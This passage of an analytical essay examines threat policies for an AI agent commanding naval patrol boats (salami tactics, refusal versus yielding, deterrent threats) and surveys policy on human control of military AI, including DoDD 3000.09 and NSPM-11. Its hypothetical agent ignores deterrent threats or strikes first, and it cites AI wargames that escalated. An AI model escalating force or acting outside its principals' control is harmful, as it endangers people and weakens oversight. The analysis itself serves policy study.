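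The hardest option to counter is a gradual advance, which Schelling discussed under the name "salami tactics". The coercer sends no ultimatum, so the target has no threat to refuse. Each month the coercer stations a ship in another tenth of the patrol zone. The target loses 1 with each step but would lose 3 by driving the ship out, so an agent that considers each step separately allows it. After ten months the target has lost 10, as much as it would have lost by withdrawing.

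To prevent this, the agent would have to be willing to lose 3 over a step worth 1, and the coercer would have to know it. The target would then be making a deterrent threat. If another threat-resistant agent commands the coercer's ships, that agent may ignore the threat, and the two sides will have to fight over the first tenth or divide the zone.

Small *demands* backed by threats are easier to deal with. An agent that concedes any demand worth less than 1 because it seems harmless could lose nearly everything in ten or eleven requests. Its designer can prevent this by having it measure the total change from a map fixed on a certain date. The argument for refusal applies to these demands, since they are ordinary threats on a smaller scale, but it doesn't cover how to respond to a ship that simply arrives and stays.

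### Fewer threats and more attacks

A policy of refusal reduces the number of threats but makes it more likely that a coercer will carry out each one. Suppose the navy encounters 100 potential coercers, each of which would carry out any threat it made if the navy refused. If the navy's agent always yields, all 100 make threats, and the navy loses 1,000 in total but suffers no attacks. If the agent always refuses and only 20 still make threats, the navy loses 600 but suffers 20 attacks.

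Refusal is better by the principal's own accounts, but each attack may also kill people or start a larger conflict. If every sinking carried a 1% chance of a war in which the principal would lose 3,000, the average loss from a refused threat would double from 30 to 60. The principal would then lose 1,200 from the 20 attacks, more than it would lose by yielding to everyone. Refusal would be worthwhile only if fewer than one in six potential coercers still made a threat, rather than fewer than one in three. People outside the dispute would have even more reason to prefer an agent that yields, because they share the danger of a war but may gain nothing when refusal deters threats.

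The balance changes again if the agent also disregards deterrent threats, as it might if its policy depends only on payoffs. A neighbour that could once keep the boats in port by threatening to sink them must now give up the waters, pay for mines and ships to block them, or attack the boats before they sail. A policy meant to protect what the navy already has would then give its neighbours a reason to arm or strike first, and the navy might lose boats in harbour to a neighbour that would otherwise have only issued a warning.

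Ignoring deterrent threats does little harm if the agent has no orders to expand and its neighbours can see that, but enormous harm if the agent is deciding whether to attack and the deterrent is nuclear retaliation. A designer therefore has good reason to make the agent heed deterrent threats, even if it then concedes to some compellent threats disguised as deterrent ones.

### Analysts on autonomous forces

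Military analysts have mostly not asked how to coerce a force commanded by an AI agent that refuses to concede to threats. Lonergan, for example, instead considers whether states can deter others from building or using military AI, and whether AI helps a state to deter. But she points out that the target of a deterrent threat may be a private company, since companies develop most advanced AI. A coercer facing a threat-resistant agent might similarly threaten the company that maintains it, if that company could change the agent's behaviour with a software update.

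*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), an earlier RAND study, recommended that theorists explicitly account for AI and autonomous systems. It also recommended testing new systems and operating concepts for their potential to escalate a crisis, and running more wargames.

However, wargames may not show how a real force would behave. In a reply to Payne published by War on the Rocks, researchers ran AI wargames with no specified goals and let the models describe their moves instead of choosing from a menu. They suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions, though they ran each of three cases only a few times and could not separate the two explanations. If they are right, a navy's orders to its agent could affect a crisis as much as the agent's policy on threats. For example, an agent told to hold the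 zone regardless of losses might attack in a situation where one told to keep its boats safe would stay put.

### Governments on human control

Governments have said much more about who decides to use force than about who decides whether to concede. After President Trump met President Xi in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An automated strike on the patrol boats might violate that principle, if it counted as a major operation. An agent that refused to move its boats would not violate it, because staying in place does not launch an operation.

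In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight over nuclear command systems that use AI. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes that China, India and Pakistan abstained. A vote against the resolution does not prove that a government wants to automate its launches.

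On 21 November 2026, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers such weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference gave a group of experts two more years to draft a text and put off deciding whether it would be binding. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that in 2025 the group had no agreed definition of these weapons and paid particular attention to the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment".

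American policy is more specific. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons, which includes systems that operators can override but that choose and attack targets without further input. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft law that would also require systems to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

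The American military is preparing to use more of these systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in December on efforts to set up a command that the defence secretary had proposed about two months earlier.

The American rule that bears most directly on a policy of refusal is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June. It requires all AI that national security agencies adopt, not only weapons, to be "steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and steerability as the ability to shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives. It also orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable such a system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and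 approval. That would make it harder for a coercer to succeed by threatening the agent's supplier.

But the same requirements preserve officials' power to correct or redirect the agent. An American force built to this standard could refuse an ultimatum on its own, but a coercer that had read the memorandum would have good reason to send its demands to the U.S. government instead.
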